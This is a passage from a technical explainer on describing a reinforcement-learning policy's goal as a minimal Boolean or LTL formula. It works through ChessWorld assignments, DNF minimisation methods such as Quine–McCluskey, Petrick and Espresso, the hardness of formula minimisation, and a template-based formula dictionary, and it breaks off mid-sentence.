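# Reading a policy's goal as the simplest Boolean or temporal formula

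## Policies, propositions and sets of satisfying assignments

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, the agent, to act in an environment by giving it numerical rewards. The training produces a policy, which is a rule that takes the current state of the environment and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. In many modern systems the rule is a neural network, and its weights do not show what the policy's goal is. One proposal is to express the goal as a logical formula. An engineer lists some basic statements about the environment that can be true or false, collects the situations the agent seems to be aiming for, and looks for a short formula that is true in those situations and in no others. In ordinary words, such a formula might be "eventually reach region A, and never enter region B."

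A formula offered as a statement of a policy's goal is a readout. Whether it matches the collected situations is a matter of logic that one can usually check, but researchers disagree about how far anyone can determine whether those situations are what guides the policy.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of an environment has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function that attaches a number to each step. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards along a run. Later rewards usually count for less: one that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value, for some γ a little below 1. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each starting state s:

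V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Suppose the agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its target, and γ is 0.98. A state three moves from the target then has a value of about 0.96, and a state ten moves away about 0.83. So the value function mixes information about where the reward is with information about how far away it is.

### ChessWorld

We can illustrate the rest with ChessWorld, a small environment that Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) built in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* to test agents that follow logical instructions. The agent is a white king on an ordinary chessboard with five black pieces: a queen, a rook, a knight, a bishop and a pawn. The state is the square the king stands on. At each step the king moves one square in any of the eight directions or stays where it is.

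A proposition is a basic fact about the environment that is true or false in each state. ChessWorld has five propositions, one for each black piece, and a piece's proposition is true on every square that the piece occupies or attacks. These are called the piece's squares, so a rook square is one that the rook occupies or attacks. The labelling function maps each state to the propositions true in it. An assignment specifies whether each proposition is true or false, and the usual notation lists only the true ones. The assignment {queen, rook} therefore means that the queen and the rook each occupy or attack the square, and that the knight, the bishop and the pawn do not.

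Five propositions allow 2⁵ = 32 assignments on paper. Most of them never occur, because the pieces stand where they stand. The possible assignments are those that occur in at least one state, and Giuri and colleagues list twelve:

| True propositions | Assignments |
|---|---|
| One | {queen}, {rook}, {knight}, {bishop}, {pawn} |
| Two | {queen, rook}, {queen, bishop}, {knight, rook}, {bishop, rook}, {knight, bishop} |
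| Three | {queen, pawn, bishop}, {queen, pawn, rook} |

The list leaves out the empty assignment, in which no piece attacks the square, but it almost certainly belongs there and would bring the total to thirteen. The paper's picture of the board shades the squares that at least one piece attacks and leaves others unshaded. In some of its tasks, the king must avoid every square the five pieces attack until it reaches its target, which it could hardly do without free squares to walk on. The omission doesn't affect a formula like "queen and rook", but it matters for formulas containing "not", since "not queen" is true on every free square.

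### How a formula picks out a set

A Boolean formula combines propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and defines the set of possible assignments that make it true. In ChessWorld, the set for "queen ∧ pawn" contains two assignments, {queen, pawn, bishop} and {queen, pawn, rook}. No possible assignment satisfies "queen ∧ knight", because no square lies under both pieces. "And" gives the intersection of two sets, "or" gives their union, and "not" gives a set's complement within the possible assignments.

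Going the other way, from a set to a formula, there is a mechanical recipe. Take a literal to be a proposition or its negation. For each assignment in the set, write the conjunction of literals that describes it completely, then join these conjunctions with "or". The result is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, which is an OR of ANDs of literals; "(queen ∧ ¬rook) ∨ knight" is a plain example. The recipe always works for a non-empty set, but the formulae it yields are long. Giuri and colleagues give a case with four propositions a, b, c and d, in which all sixteen assignments can occur and the set is

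{a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}.

The recipe produces four conjunctions of four literals each. In all four, a is true and c is false, while b and d take every combination of values, so the two-literal formula "a ∧ ¬c" has the same satisfying assignments.

Those two formulae are logically equivalent because they agree on every assignment. ChessWorld allows a looser kind of agreement. Only one row of the table, {queen, pawn, bishop}, contains both the pawn and the bishop, so "pawn ∧ bishop" and "queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop" pick out the same set. They are not logically equivalent, since they differ on the four assignments in which the pawn and the bishop are true and the queen is false, but none of these four occurs on the board. Such assignments are called don't-cares, meaning that the formula may take either value on them, usually because they cannot occur.

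Only thirteen of the 32 assignments are possible, so the other nineteen are don't-cares. For any given set of possible assignments, 2¹⁹, or 524,288, logically inequivalent formulae pick out that set, and each can be written in infinitely many ways. Taking the shortest is one way to choose among them, but finding the shortest is itself a hard problem.

### Goals that take time

A Boolean formula describes a single moment, but many goals concern a whole run, such as doing one thing before another or never going to a certain place. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that can express these goals. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, the sequence of assignments that a run of the agent produces.

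- F means "eventually". F rook is true if the king stands on a rook square at some step.
- G means "always". G ¬knight is true if the king never stands on a knight square.
- X means "next". X queen is true if the king stands on a queen square one step from now.
- U means "until". ¬knight U rook is true if the king reaches a rook square at some step and stands on no knight square before then.

In the last example, the ban on knight squares covers only the steps before arrival, so a king that arrives on a {knight, rook} square has succeeded. Operators can also be nested. For example, F G queen is true of a run in which the king at some point enters the queen's squares and never leaves them.

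An automaton for a task is a diagram of stages joined by arrows. The current stage records how much of the task the agent has done. After each step, the new assignment determines which arrow to follow. The run succeeds if it reaches an accepting stage or, for tasks without an end, keeps returning to one.

### Where a goal set comes from

The goal set is the set of assignments or states that the agent is taken to be aiming for. The discussion so far treats this set as given, but in practice somebody has to supply it.

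The goal set can come from a task that the designer gives the agent. For example, F (pawn ∧ F rook) requires the agent to reach a pawn square and, at the same moment or later, a rook square. In ChessWorld, the arrow from "nothing done" to "pawn reached" carries the assignments {pawn} and {queen, pawn, bishop}, for which "pawn ∧ ¬rook" is a short description. A king that lands on {queen, pawn, rook} skips the middle stage and completes the task immediately. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, a successor to an earlier paper of the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) compute one such formula for the assignments that advance the task and another for those the agent must avoid, and feed both to the policy. The goal set is known from the instruction, but a trained policy can fail to follow its instruction. The method also needs a known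 labelling function, which Jackermeier and colleagues name as a limitation.

A second source is a learned value function that takes a goal as an extra argument. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) introduced such a function, which gives the value of an action in a state when the agent is heading for a given goal. An ordinary value function gives only one number per state, so it doesn't separate the goals. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove that in deterministic environments, where a goal state earns either a high or a low final reward, each task corresponds to exactly one set of desired goals. Their goals are states, so the labelling function still has to translate them into assignments. This translation fails if two squares carry the same assignment and only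 one of them is a goal, because no formula about the five pieces can distinguish them.

Often there is no recorded task or value function of this kind, and only the policy's behaviour is available. In *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023) consider formulae with one part under F, for what the policy tries to achieve, and one part under G, for the conditions it maintains along the way. They train a new policy for each candidate formula and compare its action probabilities with those of the policy they want to explain. A local search moves to a neighbouring formula that matches better, and stops when there is none. Their later paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026), describes robot policies in a relative of LTL designed for continuous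 signals. In this line of work, the formula is the guess about the goal, and there is no separate goal set to check it against.

### Exact and faithful

A formula is exact for a set of assignments if it is true of every assignment in the set and false of every other possible assignment. "Pawn ∧ bishop" is exact for the set that contains only {queen, pawn, bishop}, as checking all thirteen cases confirms. "Bishop" alone is not exact for that set, because it is also true of {bishop}, {queen, bishop}, {bishop, rook} and {knight, bishop}.

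A readout is faithful if it states what guides the policy, including in situations outside the data behind it. A table of assignments cannot establish this. Suppose a king was rewarded in training for reaching {queen, pawn, bishop} squares and now reliably walks to one. Both "pawn ∧ bishop" and "queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop" are exact. If the black queen is then removed from the board, the shorter formula is still true on the old target squares, while the longer one is true nowhere. If the king keeps going there, the longer formula did not guide it. The shorter one may not have guided it either, because the policy may have learned only the route to a particular corner of the board. A rule that prefers short formulae would have chosen "pawn ∧ bishop" from the start because of its length, not because of any evidence about the king.

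The same gap opens with temporal formulae, even when the designer wrote the formula and the policy satisfies it every time. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives an example from FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset),

where the last clause requires that a visit to a square marked "act" be followed, sooner or later, by a visit to one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves each. One passes through "act" and later through "reset". The other never touches "act", so the clause holds on it for want of an occasion. Bacchiani's test is to ask whether the path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, which means that the visit to "reset" plays no part in its success.

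The clause may still have influenced a policy that takes this path. The agent might have learned to avoid "act" because entering it creates an obligation, or it might have found the route first and never encountered the clause. The path is the same in both cases, so Bacchiani treats the clause's influence on training as a separate question with its own tests.

Researchers disagree about how much of this gap a readout can close. Some think the readout can be exact, because the task or a value function of the right form already contains the goal set. Others think an observer who lacks such a set can still infer the goal from behaviour, above all from how strongly the policy prefers one action to another across many states. Sceptics argue that behaviour does not settle the goal without further assumptions about the agent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy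 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity when nobody knows how rationally the agent plans.

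## Finding the shortest formula for a given set

Once the goal set is agreed, the task is to find the shortest formula that describes it exactly. Engineers worked on this problem in the 1950s, when a shorter formula meant fewer parts in a switching circuit. The same methods work on the set of squares a chess king is heading for. However, finding the shortest formula doesn't show whether that set is what guides the king.

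### Merging assignments

The search starts from the trivial DNF, which has one full conjunction for each assignment. For the earlier set {a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, this formula has 16 literals. Willard Quine published a systematic way of shortening such formulae in 1952, and Edward McCluskey extended it in 1956. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm writes each assignment as a string of bits, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the order a, b, c, d, the set becomes 1000, 1100, 1001 and 1101.

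Two strings can merge if they differ in exactly one position. The strings 1000 and 1100 differ only in b, so they merge into the pattern 1-00, where the dash means either value. The algorithm tries every pair of strings, then every pair of the resulting patterns, and continues until nothing merges. Two patterns can merge only if their dashes are in the same positions.

| Round | Merged | Result |
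|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 and 1100 | 1-00 |
| 1 | 1000 and 1001 | 100- |
| 1 | 1100 and 1101 | 110- |
| 1 | 1001 and 1101 | 1-01 |
| 2 | 1-00 and 1-01 | 1-0- |
| 2 | 100- and 110- | 1-0- |

Both merges in the second round give 1-0-, which means that a is true, c is false, and b and d can take either value. This is the formula "a ∧ ¬c", which has two literals instead of the original 16.

A pattern that cannot be merged further is a prime implicant. An implicant of a set is a conjunction that is true only on assignments in the set, and it is prime if dropping any one of its literals would let in an assignment from outside. Here, dropping ¬c would let in {a, c}, and dropping a would let in the empty assignment. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye et al., 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the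 processor fail together. The pair "power supply and disk 1" is an implicant but is not prime, because the power supply failure alone brings the server down. "Disk 1 and disk 2" is prime, because neither failure is enough without the other.

A shortest DNF needs only prime implicants, because we can replace any term that is not prime with a prime implicant that has fewer literals and covers at least as much.

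### Choosing which terms to keep

"a ∧ ¬c" was the only prime implicant of its set, so there was nothing to choose. Most sets have several. Take the goal that at least one of a, b and c is true and at least one is false. Six of the eight assignments satisfy it, all except 000 and 111, and merging produces six prime implicants that cover two assignments each. The covering table shows which covers which:

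| | 100 | 101 | 010 | 110 | 001 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: a ∧ ¬b | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| L: b ∧ ¬c | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| M: c ∧ ¬a | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| N: a ∧ ¬c | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| P: b ∧ ¬a | | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Q: c ∧ ¬b | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |

We need the fewest rows that together have a tick in every column. If a column has only one tick, we have to keep the row containing it, which engineers call an essential prime implicant. This table has none, since every column has two ticks.

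Stanley Petrick described a method for such cases in 1956. It turns the choice of rows into a logical formula of its own. Column 100 requires K or N, column 101 requires K or Q, and so on for the other four:

(K ∨ N) ∧ (K ∨ Q) ∧ (L ∨ P) ∧ (L ∨ N) ∧ (M ∨ Q) ∧ (M ∨ P)

The first two brackets together amount to K ∨ (N ∧ Q), the next two to L ∨ (N ∧ P), and the last two to M ∨ (P ∧ Q). Multiplying these out, and deleting any combination that contains a smaller one, leaves five ways to cover the table: KLM, NPQ, KLPQ, KMNP and LMNQ. Two of them need only three rows, so the shortest DNF is a tie between

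(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (c ∧ ¬a) and (a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (b ∧ ¬a) ∨ (c ∧ ¬b).

Cruder methods can mistake a combination with four rows for the shortest one. Removing any row from one of these combinations would leave an assignment uncovered, yet each is longer than necessary. Tsui and colleagues likewise warn against confusing a minimal set of conditions, from which nothing can be removed, with a smallest one.

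The shortest formula also leaves out some ways of satisfying the goal. For example, "a ∧ ¬c" satisfies this goal but isn't a term in the formula built from K, L and M. Listing every irreducible way of satisfying the goal requires the full set of prime implicants.

### Don't-cares

When some assignments cannot occur (don't-cares), the algorithm can use them to merge strings further. It adds them to the list of strings before merging, but gives them no columns in the covering table, since no term has to cover them.

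One goal set in ChessWorld consists of {queen, pawn, bishop} and {queen, pawn, rook}. In the order queen, rook, knight, bishop, pawn, these are the strings 10011 and 11001. They differ in two positions, so they cannot merge, and without don't-cares the shortest DNF spells out both strings in full, using ten literals. But eight strings fit the pattern 1---1, and the other six never occur on the board, so they can be treated as don't-cares. All eight strings then merge into "queen ∧ pawn".

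As with the removed queen, the shorter formula is a safe substitute only while the pieces stay where they are. If someone moves the knight so that it, the queen and the pawn all attack the same square, the ten-literal formula is false of that square but "queen ∧ pawn" is true of it.

If the list of possible assignments comes from recorded runs instead of a full map of the environment, it may omit assignments that are possible but rare. The algorithm will wrongly treat these as don't-cares and give them whichever values make the formula shorter.

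### Espresso and other shortcuts

The list of prime implicants can become enormous. The goal in the covering table required at least one and at most two of three propositions to be true. Its natural extension to n propositions requires at least a third and at most two thirds to be true. Each prime implicant of the extended goal makes n/3 propositions true and another n/3 false, and leaves the rest free. There are 90 of these prime implicants for six propositions, 1,680 for nine, and about 5.6 trillion for thirty.

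Espresso, a program that Robert Brayton and colleagues developed at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1980s, never makes the full list. It starts from any DNF for the set and repeats three operations:

- Expand drops literals from each term for as long as the term stays clear of assignments outside the set.
- Irredundant deletes terms whose assignments the other terms already cover.
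- Reduce adds literals back to a term, shrinking it towards the assignments that no other term covers.

Reduce makes the formula temporarily longer, but it can free the search from a dead end such as KLPQ. The term K, "a ∧ ¬b", covers 100 and 101, but Q also covers 101, so Reduce shrinks K to just 100. The next expansion can then go in a different direction and turn 100 into "a ∧ ¬c", which is N. N and P together cover everything L covered, so L can be dropped, leaving the three-term formula NPQ.

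Espresso accepts don't-cares and handles tens of propositions. Its result contains no redundant term and is usually close to the shortest DNF, but is not guaranteed to be the shortest.

A simpler shortcut is the greedy method, which repeatedly picks the prime implicant that covers the most still-uncovered assignments. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues (2008) analyse how much longer the resulting formula can be than the shortest one. With n propositions, it has at most on the order of n times as many terms. They also construct sets, with don't-cares, for which it has (n − 4)/4 times as many. For such a set with 24 propositions, the greedy method picks ten terms when two are enough.

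### Describing the complement instead

Sometimes the set itself is awkward to describe and its complement is easy. Suppose a building has five gates, and the goal is that each gate has a guard or a lock. Writing xᵢ for "gate i has a guard" and yᵢ for "gate i has a lock", the goal is

(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ y₃) ∧ (x₄ ∨ y₄) ∧ (x₅ ∨ y₅).

A DNF has to list the combinations, such as guards at all five gates, or guards at four and a lock at the fifth. This takes 2⁵ = 32 terms of five literals each, or 160 literals in total. No equivalent DNF has fewer terms. Every term must guarantee protection at every gate, so it must contain xᵢ or yᵢ, without a negation, for each i. There are 32 assignments in which every gate has exactly one of the two protections. Any two of them differ at some gate, where one has only a guard and the other only a lock, so no single term can cover both and each assignment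 needs its own term.

The complement is that some gate has neither:

(¬x₁ ∧ ¬y₁) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ ¬y₂) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ ¬y₃) ∨ (¬x₄ ∧ ¬y₄) ∨ (¬x₅ ∧ ¬y₅)

This formula has five terms and ten literals, and putting "not" in front of the whole formula turns it back into a description of the goal. With n gates, it has n terms instead of 2ⁿ, so for twenty gates it has twenty terms instead of over a million.

The number of assignments in a set doesn't show whether the set or its complement has the shorter DNF. Of the 1,024 assignments to ten propositions, 243 satisfy the goal and 781 do not, yet the larger set has the shorter DNF. To avoid returning the longer formula, a program can minimise both the set and its complement and keep the shorter result, but this requires a second search.

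### What counts as simplest

The shortest formula for a set depends on what counts toward length and which symbols are allowed. In ChessWorld, the shortest DNF for the set {bishop, rook}, {knight, rook} is "(bishop ∧ rook) ∨ (knight ∧ rook)", which has four literals. If formulae may nest "or" inside "and", the equivalent formula "rook ∧ (bishop ∨ knight)" has only three.

The goal from the covering table shows how much can change. In the last row of the next table, ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true.

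| Formula | Literals or propositions written | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial DNF | 18 | 26 |
| (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (b ∧ ¬c) ∨ (c ∧ ¬a) | 6 | 8 |
| (a ∧ ¬c) ∨ (b ∧ ¬a) ∨ (c ∧ ¬b) | 6 | 8 |
| (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b ∧ c) | 6 | 6 |
| (a ⊕ b) ∨ (b ⊕ c) | 4 | 3 |

The three middle formulae have the same number of literals, but "at least one, but not all" has the fewest operators. If the grammar includes ⊕, a fourth formula, "a differs from b, or b differs from c", is shorter than all three. These formulae all have the same satisfying assignments, but each could easily give a reader a different idea of what the agent is trying to do.

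The effect grows with the number of propositions. Consider the goal that an odd number of n propositions be true. No two satisfying assignments differ in just one position, so no terms can be merged, and the shortest DNF needs a separate term for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ assignments. Describing the complement instead doesn't help, because the goal that an even number be true also needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. *The complexity of formula minimization* points out that a single exclusive-or gate with n inputs is enough. A designer who leaves ⊕ out of the grammar therefore makes such goals count as complicated.

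The choice of propositions also affects the length of the shortest formula. If ChessWorld had included a proposition "minor piece", true on squares that the bishop or the knight occupies or attacks, the three-literal formula above would have shrunk to "rook ∧ minor piece".

The tie between the two three-term formulae is logically harmless because they agree on all eight assignments. But a tie that depends on don't-cares can matter a great deal. If one square in an environment has both a door and a mat, and no other square has either, then "door" and "mat" are both one-literal formulae that exactly describe the set containing only that square. If somebody moves the mat, they describe different squares. A minimiser will return one of them, perhaps the first alphabetically, without showing that there was another.

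### How hard the problem is

Espresso and the greedy method give approximate answers, and complexity theory gives good reason to think that no fast method always finds the shortest DNF. A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The input here is a truth table with N = 2ⁿ rows for n propositions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that one can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, which they write as P ≠ NP. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity.

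William Masek proved in 1979 that it is NP-complete to decide, from a truth table, whether a set has a DNF with at most k terms. He never published his long proof, and Allender and colleagues give a much shorter one. They start from a covering problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether k sets from a given collection can cover all the given elements.

The proof translates each element into an assignment v and each set into an assignment w, so that an element belongs to a set exactly when every proposition true in v is also true in w. The assignments for the elements form the goal set. Any other assignment whose true propositions are all true in some w is a don't-care, and everything else lies outside the goal. For each w, the conjunction of the negations of all propositions false in w covers, within the goal set, exactly the elements of the corresponding set. A DNF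 with k terms therefore exists exactly when k sets cover all the elements. The translation uses few enough propositions to keep the truth table small. Adding two more propositions eliminates the don't-cares and lengthens the shortest DNF by a known number of terms. Minimisation is therefore NP-complete with or without don't-cares, and so intractable assuming only that P ≠ NP.

Getting close to the minimum is hard too. Allender and colleagues show that, for some constant γ above zero, no polynomial-time method always comes within a factor of (log N)^γ of the fewest terms. They assume that not every NP problem can be solved in quasipolynomial time, which is 2 raised to a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Vitaly Feldman independently proved a limit of the same form, assuming only that P ≠ NP. *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions* (2008) raises the factor to n^(1−ε),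 for any ε above zero, under the same assumption as Allender and colleagues. That nearly matches the greedy method's worst-case guarantee, which is therefore close to the best possible for a fast method.

These results concern sets whose shortest formula is long, so they are less relevant to readouts. A set with a k-term DNF has at most 2ᵏ prime implicants. Allender and colleagues note that an algorithm can therefore decide whether such a DNF exists in time polynomial in N and 2^(k²). For k = 3, 2^(k²) is only 512. A formula that a person would want to read has few terms, so a program can find it quickly if the table is a manageable size.

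The table is often the main obstacle, since it doubles with every added proposition and has more than a trillion rows at forty propositions. An engineer may then prefer to list only the possible assignments, sorted into goal and non-goal, and treat everything else as a don't-care. This makes the input much shorter, but the guarantee for small k no longer applies. According to Allender and colleagues, a proof by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant shows that, for some ε above zero, coming within a factor of n^ε of the fewest terms in this version is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

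#### Formulae with more nesting

A DNF has two layers, with an "or" on top and "and"s below. Ilango (2020), in *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard*, extends the hardness result to formulae with any fixed number of layers, two or more, and measures size by the number of literals instead of terms. If a polynomial-time method could find the minimum size of such a formula from a truth table, every problem in NP would have a randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithm.

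When nesting is unlimited, deciding whether a given truth table has a formula in "and", "or" and "not" with at most s literals is called the minimum formula size problem. In 2021 Ilango proved that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether an AND of clauses, each an OR of three literals, has a satisfying assignment.

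ETH turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis.

Ilango's 2021 theorem still shows that minimising unrestricted formulae is hard if ETH holds, but ETH is false, so the theorem is no longer a reason to think the problem is hard. The same applies to his 2020 proof for circuits with don't-cares, which also assumed ETH. In July 2026, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits* (2026) still listed the result for Boolean formula size as holding "under ETH". Minimising formulae may still be hard because, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure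 of ETH doesn't make its consequences false.

Allender and colleagues also cite an earlier hardness result that does not depend on ETH. It concerns circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to formulae up to a polynomial change in size. No polynomial-time method can approximate their minimum size within a factor of N^(1−ε) unless Blum integers are easy to factor. A Blum integer is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Cryptographers can use such integers to build functions that have small formulae but are hard to distinguish from random functions, which almost always need huge formulae. A fast way to measure formula size would distinguish the two kinds of function, and this would make it possible to factor the integers. This is weaker support than NP-hardness, because factoring might be easy even if P ≠ NP.

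The new 3-SAT algorithm does not affect the results for DNF and for a fixed number of layers. Some of these need only P ≠ NP, and the others assume that NP has no quasipolynomial-time algorithms, deterministic or randomised. The new algorithm is far too slow to refute either assumption, because even a quasipolynomial algorithm would need an exponent that is a power of log n, and the new exponent is only slightly smaller than n. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

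The new algorithm probably won't help anyone minimise a formula in practice either. A common exact method uses a SAT solver to check whether any formula of size s fits the table, and lowers s until none does. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind today's solvers.

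### Counting the sets

This hardness doesn't matter in ChessWorld, which has only five propositions. Each can appear in a conjunction plain, negated or not at all, so there are 3⁵ = 243 conjunctions. These form 29,403 pairs and about 2.4 million triples, and a computer can test them all against a goal set in moments.

The number of possible goal sets depends heavily on which assignments can occur. If five propositions vary freely, there are 32 assignments and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 sets. Many of these sets are equivalent for this problem, because renaming the propositions, swapping a proposition with its negation, or swapping the set with its complement doesn't change the number of literals in the shortest formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Counting equivalent sets as one leaves 616,126. The twelve possible assignments that Giuri and colleagues list for ChessWorld allow just 2¹² = 4,096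 sets, or 8,192 with the empty assignment included. That is few enough to compute a short formula for every set in advance and look it up when an agent needs it.

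## Looking up formulae with templates, complements and a fallback

Giuri and colleagues built a nearly complete lookup table for ChessWorld to give a policy short descriptions of what to do next. Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so their program writes out thousands of formulae of a few standard shapes, works out which set of assignments each one describes, and stores the first formula it finds for each set in a dictionary. When the policy needs a description of a set, the program looks up the formula stored for it.

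### From a task to two sets

The sets come from a task written in LTL. The program translates the task into an automaton and searches for accepting runs, which are routes through the automaton's stages that satisfy the task. Each step of a route yields two sets of possible assignments. The reach set contains the assignments that move the automaton to the next stage on the route, and the avoid set contains those that move it to any other stage. Assignments that leave the stage unchanged belong to neither set.

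For F (pawn ∧ F rook), the reach formula at the first step is "pawn ∧ ¬rook" if the route goes through "pawn reached". The avoid set contains only {queen, pawn, rook}, with the formula "pawn ∧ rook", even though a king that lands on such a square completes the whole task at once. The square is in the avoid set only because it takes the automaton off this route. On the route that goes straight from "nothing done" to "done", the two formulae swap places.

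The policy follows one route at a time. The program picks the route with the highest learned value from the king's current square, and picks again whenever the stage changes. Two kings with the same task can therefore receive opposite formulae if one starts next to a {queen, pawn, rook} square and the other far from it. So the formulae describe one way of doing the task, which may allow others.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) introduced this scheme of routes and sets, but its system gives the policy the sets themselves instead of formulae. The system learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each assignment, adds up the vectors of the assignments in a set, and passes the sum through a small network. A second network processes the steps of the route from last to first, because the earliest steps matter most for the next action.

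Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on sixteen complex tasks in three environments: a grid of letters, a simulated robot among coloured zones, and a plane with overlapping regions. They compared it with LTL2Action, which encodes the text of the LTL formula directly, and GCRL-LTL, which completes one subtask at a time. After 15 million training steps, DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the task, and matched or beat the other two methods on all sixteen. The largest gap was on a task with overlapping regions, where DeepLTL succeeded every time, LTL2Action 63 per cent of the time and GCRL-LTL never.

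DeepLTL has a weakness when many propositions can be true together. Each assignment has its own vector, so the input doesn't show that {queen} and {queen, rook} have the queen in common, and the policy has to learn this from experience. A formula shows the overlap because "queen" and "queen ∧ rook" contain the same symbol. Giuri and colleagues argue that a policy that has learned to achieve a and to achieve b can then use what it has learned about "and" to achieve "a ∧ b".

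### Filling the dictionary

The program first records the empty set so that formulae never true on the board aren't added later. It then works through six templates. The counts below follow from the limits that Giuri and colleagues set for ChessWorld's five propositions.

| Template, in order of entry | Example | Formulae |
|---|---|---|
| Any of one to four propositions | rook ∨ pawn | 30 |
| All of one to four propositions | queen ∧ pawn | 30 |
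| Any of two to four, and all of one or two others | (bishop ∨ knight) ∧ rook | 95 |
| Both of two, and none of one to three others | queen ∧ rook ∧ ¬pawn | 70 |
| Any of one to four, and none of one to four others | pawn ∧ ¬queen | 180 |
| Any of one to four, except where one or two given conjunctions hold | (knight ∨ queen) ∧ ¬(queen ∧ rook) | 3,300 |

The conjunctions in the last template have two or three propositions each. Within a template, formulae with fewer propositions generally go in first.

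When the program enters a formula in the dictionary, it also enters the formula's negation, which describes the complementary set of assignments. For example, it enters "¬(rook ∨ pawn)" along with "rook ∨ pawn". This avoids the second search that a minimiser would need and brings the total to 7,410 formulae. If a formula describes a set that is already in the dictionary, the program keeps the earlier entry. Each set therefore has only one formula, so the policy doesn't have to learn that two different formulae mean the same thing.

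Most of the 7,410 formulae are duplicates in this sense. If we count the empty assignment as possible, they cover only about 1,400 different sets, or roughly one in six of the 8,192. For any other set, the program falls back on the trivial DNF.

Giuri and colleagues chose the templates to suit the sets that LTL tasks typically produce, so the fallback should be needed less often than these numbers suggest. But ordinary instructions can still trigger it. Suppose the king must reach either a pawn square or a square that the queen and the rook share. The formula "pawn ∨ (queen ∧ rook)" has three literals. No template joins a single proposition to a conjunction with "or", and with the empty assignment counted, no other entry describes the same set. The set has four assignments, so the policy receives a formula with twenty literals.

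### Is the first formula the shortest?

Giuri and colleagues state that choosing the first formula entered for a set implicitly selects the one with the fewest operators. This isn't always true. Take the goal set that contains only {pawn}, and suppose that their list of twelve possible assignments is complete. The first matching entry is

¬(queen ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ bishop),

which is the complement of an entry from the first template. It picks out {pawn} because each of the other eleven assignments contains at least one of those four pieces. It has four operators. The formula "pawn ∧ ¬queen" picks out the same set with two, because the queen is present in both of the other assignments that contain the pawn. But it comes from the fifth template, by which time the set already has a formula.

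For {queen} and {knight}, the dictionary also returns a list of the four absent pieces, which uses four operators, although "queen ∧ ¬(rook ∨ bishop)" and "knight ∧ ¬(rook ∨ bishop)" need only three.

All three exceptions disappear if the empty assignment can occur. "¬(queen ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ bishop)" is also true on a free square, so the formula now describes a set of two assignments, and {pawn} gets "pawn ∧ ¬queen". Even then, the dictionary doesn't always return the shortest formula. For "knight ∨ (queen ∧ ¬rook)", which has three operators, it returns "(knight ∨ queen) ∧ ¬(queen ∧ rook)", which has four. The shorter formula fits none of the templates, so it was never a candidate, and the claim about the dictionary still holds.

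An extra operator or two matters little, but the empty assignment can also make a formula wrong. In one of the ChessWorld tasks,

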